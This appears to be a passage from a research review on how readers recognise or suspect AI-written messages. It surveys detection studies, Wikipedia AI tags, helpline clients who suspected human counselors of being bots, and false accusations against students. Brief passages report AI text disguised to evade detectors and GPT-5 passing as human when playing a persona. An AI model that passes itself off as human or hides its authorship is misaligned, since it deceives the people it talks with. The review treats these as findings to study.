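Some people who often write with AI are very good at recognizing AI-generated text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge 60 magazine and news articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. The four who didn't use AI for writing caught 56.7% of the generated articles but also flagged about half of the human ones, yet they rated their certainty at about 4 out of 5. The five who often wrote with AI caught 92.7% of the generated articles and wrongly flagged only 3.3% of the human ones. Across 300 articles, including some disguised to avoid detection, the majority vote of these five was wrong only once.

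People who didn't write with AI treated any fancy word as suspicious and often attributed a neutral tone to AI. The frequent users knew the words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial".

Five people is a small sample, but luck alone doesn't explain the result. After one early participant did almost perfectly, Russell and colleagues recruited four others with similar experience, and all four did well too. However, the skill may not last. One of the five had caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of those by a newer model, o1-pro, and none after software had disguised them.

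Russell and colleagues paid people to look for AI, which may explain why their result seems to conflict with Zhu and Molnar's finding that heavy AI users were no more suspicious than anyone else. Being able to recognize AI doesn't help a reader who isn't looking for it. An experiment in Ramos's review supports this explanation. Women chatted with a partner who was either a person or a chatbot. Those who knew in advance that it might be a chatbot identified the partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't. The experiment had only 21 participants, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap is large.

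There is fairly good evidence that practiced readers can recognize AI wording when asked to, but much weaker evidence on whether the wording makes them think of AI when nobody has mentioned it.

### Words that seem out of place

Wikipedia provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Editors who think AI wrote part of a page can add a warning tag and give a reason. For *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) collected 11,882 of these tags, about half with reasons, and surveyed 74 high school and college students in Vermont.

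The students and the editors looked for nearly opposite signs of AI. Students associated it with neutral, unemotional writing and a "refusal to commit to an opinion", while editors complained of promotional language and writing that was "too enthusiastic". Students also disagreed among themselves about whether AI writes in a flowery or a plain style, and whether it makes mistakes.

Morgenstern and colleagues argue that people often suspect AI because a text doesn't fit its setting. People expect an encyclopedia to be neutral, for example, but expect a classmate to have opinions. Many students described AI writing as "too" or "overly" something, and one found dashes "kinda out of place" in an informal conversation. This might help explain why Alex's emails raised so little suspicion, since gushing is normal in a thank-you note and polish is normal in a cover letter.

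People gave these reasons after deciding, or in answer to survey questions about AI, so the reasons may not be what first made them suspicious. The researchers also didn't check which of the tagged pages AI had written.

Someone who knows the sender can compare a message with the sender's earlier ones. If a friend who never uses capital letters suddenly sends four balanced paragraphs, the change ought to be more noticeable than any single word, but there is hardly any direct evidence for this. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examines 863 critical Amazon reviews, 36 of which clearly accused a book of being AI-written. Only one of the 36 relied mainly on a change in a known author's style. In that review, a longtime reader of Martha Stewart complained that a gardening handbook "doesn't read like her at all".

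One case in 36 isn't strong evidence against the idea, because most reviewers have probably never read anything else by the author. A friend has usually read hundreds of the sender's messages. To test the idea, researchers could show people several old messages from one sender, then a new one in either the same style or a different style, and ask for their impression of the sender without mentioning AI.

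Even if a change of style does make people suspicious, a careful sender could avoid the change by giving the chatbot some old messages to copy. Detection software also has trouble with imitation. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three detection tools, which missed between 10% and 18% of passages in which AI had been told to imitate a style, but did well on AI text written without that instruction.

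The Amazon reviews also suggest that a book's subject can bring AI to mind. About 35% of critical reviews of books on generative AI accused the book of being AI-written, compared with less than 6% in every other category. But all 13 accusations were about three books. Their authors may well have used the tools they were writing about, so the reviewers could have been responding to the subject, to real AI text, or to both.

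People sometimes accuse a writer of using AI without believing it. Two of the reviewers made the accusation about books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and may have meant only that the writing was bad. Morgenstern and colleagues showed students an exchange in which one person tells another "this feels very chatgpt", and some students took it as a rebuke for the other person's attitude. Counting accusations can therefore overstate how many readers suspect AI.

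### Suspicion in conversation

In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues paired 438 people to discuss a policy issue on a messaging app. Each person was randomly and independently assigned to use the app with or without "smart replies", which are short suggested answers that can be sent with one tap. Nobody could see whether a message they received was a smart reply. Afterward, participants read a definition of smart replies, estimated how often their partner had used them, and rated the partner.

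Participants thought less of partners they suspected of using smart replies, even after the researchers adjusted for actual use. But actual use made partners seem more cooperative and friendly.

The second result relies on the random draw that decided who could use smart replies. Simply comparing users with nonusers could mislead, because friendly people might use the replies more or less than others do. If people give higher ratings to partners who had the option, and the option matters only because partners then send the replies, the replies must have caused the higher ratings. This method, which economists call an instrumental variable, gives rather imprecise answers. The true effect on cooperation could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of the estimate to nearly twice the estimate.

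Smart replies tend to be cheerful, which probably explains why using them helped. People suspected of using them could still get low ratings because their partners were poor at telling who had used them. The correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.22, so actual use explains only about 5% of the variation in estimates. Participants could easily suspect smart replies when a curt partner had typed every word, and give a partner credit for being nice when the cheerful messages were smart replies.

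The experiment can't show whether suspicion lowered the ratings, since the researchers randomly assigned access to smart replies but couldn't assign beliefs about them. Participants gave their estimates only when asked in a survey, so they may not have suspected anything during the conversation.

Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, studied suspicion of AI that people voiced unprompted. They analyzed 75,777 WhatsApp conversations between a crisis helpline in India and clients from the end of May 2024 to March 2025. Trained counselors handled all of the conversations without AI help, but clients voiced suspicion in 1,157 of them, or 1.5%.

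The most common triggers for suspicion were counselors failing to answer a question (231 cases), repeating themselves (188), replying impersonally (161) and replying slowly (110). A human counselor with several chats open could easily do all four. Most of these triggers concern how the counselor treated the client, which suggests that an inattentive person can seem like a machine.

A language model sorted the conversations, so the triggers are its interpretation of what went wrong. The helpline also opens many chats with automated messages, and some clients may have been reacting to those. These clients were asking whether they were talking to a person, whereas a reader of Alex's email would have to suspect that a real friend had used a chatbot, which is probably a less familiar worry.

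In a conversation, the suspected person can respond. In Shah and colleagues' study, when counselors offered reassurance, 55% of clients became less suspicious and another 28% moved on. When counselors changed the subject, about half of the clients pressed the point, became frustrated or left. The study didn't randomly assign these responses, so the clients who got reassurance may have been easier to reassure.

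People don't necessarily recognize a real chatbot after a long conversation either. PsyPost describes an experiment in which judges tried to identify AI in 15-minute chats. GPT-5 passed for human 59% of the time when it was instructed to play a persona.

### Teaching, hiring and other evaluation

Molnar told Dolan that watching for AI has become part of a university instructor's job and can slide into "full-on paranoia". People outside academia seemed much less concerned. Molnar suggests the difference may arise because high stakes, as in grading or hiring, make people vigilant, or because people become skeptical only after a bad experience of their own. By April 2026, Molnar's team had begun to test these hypotheses.

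The best evidence that higher stakes make readers more suspicious comes from Freelancer.com, where employers were spending their own money and grew warier of tailored letters. But these employers could also see that well-tailored proposals no longer led to finished work, so bad experience would explain their behavior equally well. The evidence from the crisis helpline is weaker. The stakes there are high, but clients voiced suspicion in only 1.5% of their conversations with counselors.

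Researchers who run online surveys also have a lot to lose from generated answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers read responses to their own survey and suspected that AI had written 17.9% of them. Automatic checks also flagged 80% of the participants they suspected. Polish and detail seem to have influenced the researchers' judgments. But they had set out to look for AI, so their results don't show that high stakes would have made them look.

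Even if high stakes make people more suspicious, they may not make them more accurate. Paying participants for correct answers made no difference to their accuracy in the experiments by Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman. In studies that Ramos reviewed, medical school admissions readers were right 56% of the time, and university lecturers recognized 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. *Confidence without consensus?* reports 49.3% accuracy for urologists judging research abstracts.

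Teaching differs from ordinary correspondence in more than the stakes. Schools have rules about AI, colleagues warn each other about it, and a teacher may read thirty essays on the same question, which makes it easy to notice when several sound alike. Any of these could explain the vigilance Molnar describes. An experiment that tests the effect of stakes would have to keep these other factors constant, for instance by giving people the same cover letter and varying only how much they lose by choosing a bad applicant.

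The evidence on experience is even thinner. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that people who rarely used AI wrongly flagged 40.5% of real images as AI-generated, compared with 18.5% for daily users. This suggests familiarity reduces false alarms, at least with pictures. But Molnar's hypothesis is about bad experiences with other people's AI use, not familiarity with the tools.

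### When suspicion falls on the wrong person

When a reader suspects that AI wrote a message, the suspicion can be wrong more often than right. Suppose AI wrote 20 of 100 messages, and a reader suspects 60% of the AI messages and 30% of the human ones. That is 12 AI messages and 24 human ones, so two thirds of the suspected senders wrote their own messages. The reader is twice as likely to suspect an AI message as a human one, but there are four times as many human messages.

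The table applies the same calculation to rates from actual experiments, still assuming that AI wrote 20% of the messages.

| Reader | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flagged texts by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader in the example | 60% | 30% | 67% |
| University lecturers in Ramos's review | 57% | 36% | 72% |
| Russell and colleagues: people who didn't write with AI | 56.7% | 51.7% | 78% |
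| Russell and colleagues: frequent AI writers | 92.7% | 3.3% | 12% |

The result also depends on how common AI messages are. If AI wrote half of all messages, humans would have written only a third of the messages that the reader in the example flagged. If AI wrote 5%, humans would have written about 90% of the flagged messages, and even the people who often write with AI would be wrong about 40% of the people they flagged.

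All these readers had to judge whether AI wrote each text. Someone who becomes suspicious unprompted may react only to the most obvious cases, and so wrongly suspect fewer human writers. This isn't guaranteed, since practically all of the helpline clients who became suspicious were wrong.

False suspicion harms the people suspected. Hohenstein and colleagues found that suspected partners got worse ratings whether or not they had used smart replies. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Some of the accused teenagers may have used AI, but dishonesty is a poor explanation for the gap between groups.

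Students take these accusations seriously. *Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025) counts 108 Reddit posts by students who said they had been falsely accused, with an average of about 45 comments each, and 118 posts by teachers who believed they had caught someone, with an average of about 12. People post when they are upset, so these numbers can't show how often accusations are false.

Software could prevent some of these mistakes. Detection tools have improved a lot since the older research that Zhu and Molnar cited. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) finds that leading general-purpose models can tell whether a human or an AI wrote a text from that text alone. One model flagged as AI-written only 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that a specialized detector had classified as human.

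A detector that works well on news may do worse on other writing. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* cites research in which detectors were more likely to flag texts by non-native English speakers. In private life, few people would use a detector, and a false suspicion will often go unspoken, so the sender will have no chance to answer it.

### Did suspicion rise in 2025 and 2026?

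The share of helpline conversations in which clients suspected AI without being prompted rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Some of that increase may have come from counselors becoming busier or more repetitive rather than from a change in clients' attitudes, but growing awareness of chatbots is probably part of the explanation.

Zhu and Molnar found no such rise between November 2024 and their second experiment about seven months later. The two results are compatible because a few suspicious readers would barely change an average rating. If 2.6% of the readers who were told nothing about AI had been certain that Alex used it, and the rest had suspected nothing, the group's average would have fallen by 2.6% of 1.33, or about 0.03, which is less than the first experiment's margin of error.

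On Wikipedia, editors added an average of about 190 AI tags a month from October 2024 to November 2025, and about 920 a month from then until September 2026. Three editors placed 70% of all the tags, so much of the increase may have come from a few volunteers. But the number of editors adding tags also rose, from 128 in June 2026 to 163 in September. Pages with AI text may also have become more common, in which case editors could have tagged more pages without becoming more suspicious.

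Separating those possibilities requires knowing which items really came from AI. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, had this information for a year of posts on a Reddit forum where people guess whether pictures and videos are real. The forum's collective verdict was right 72% of the time. Its members tended to call real items fake, and this tendency grew over the year. They had become more inclined to suspect AI, beyond what any increase in AI content would explain.

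People who join a forum like that already want to look for AI, and these members were judging images. In *The rise of AI suspicion*, De Vos (2026) interviews a researcher who studied more than 13,000 posts there and on a similar forum, and presents the posts as part of a broader change in how people approach what they see online. That may be right for news, art and books, but someone can worry about fake videos, or tell a pollster that AI threatens honesty, and still not wonder whether AI wrote a sister's birthday message.

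Zhu and Molnar's second experiment is still the best evidence on ordinary personal messages. It dates from mid-2025, so it can't show whether people have become more suspicious of such messages in the year and a half since.
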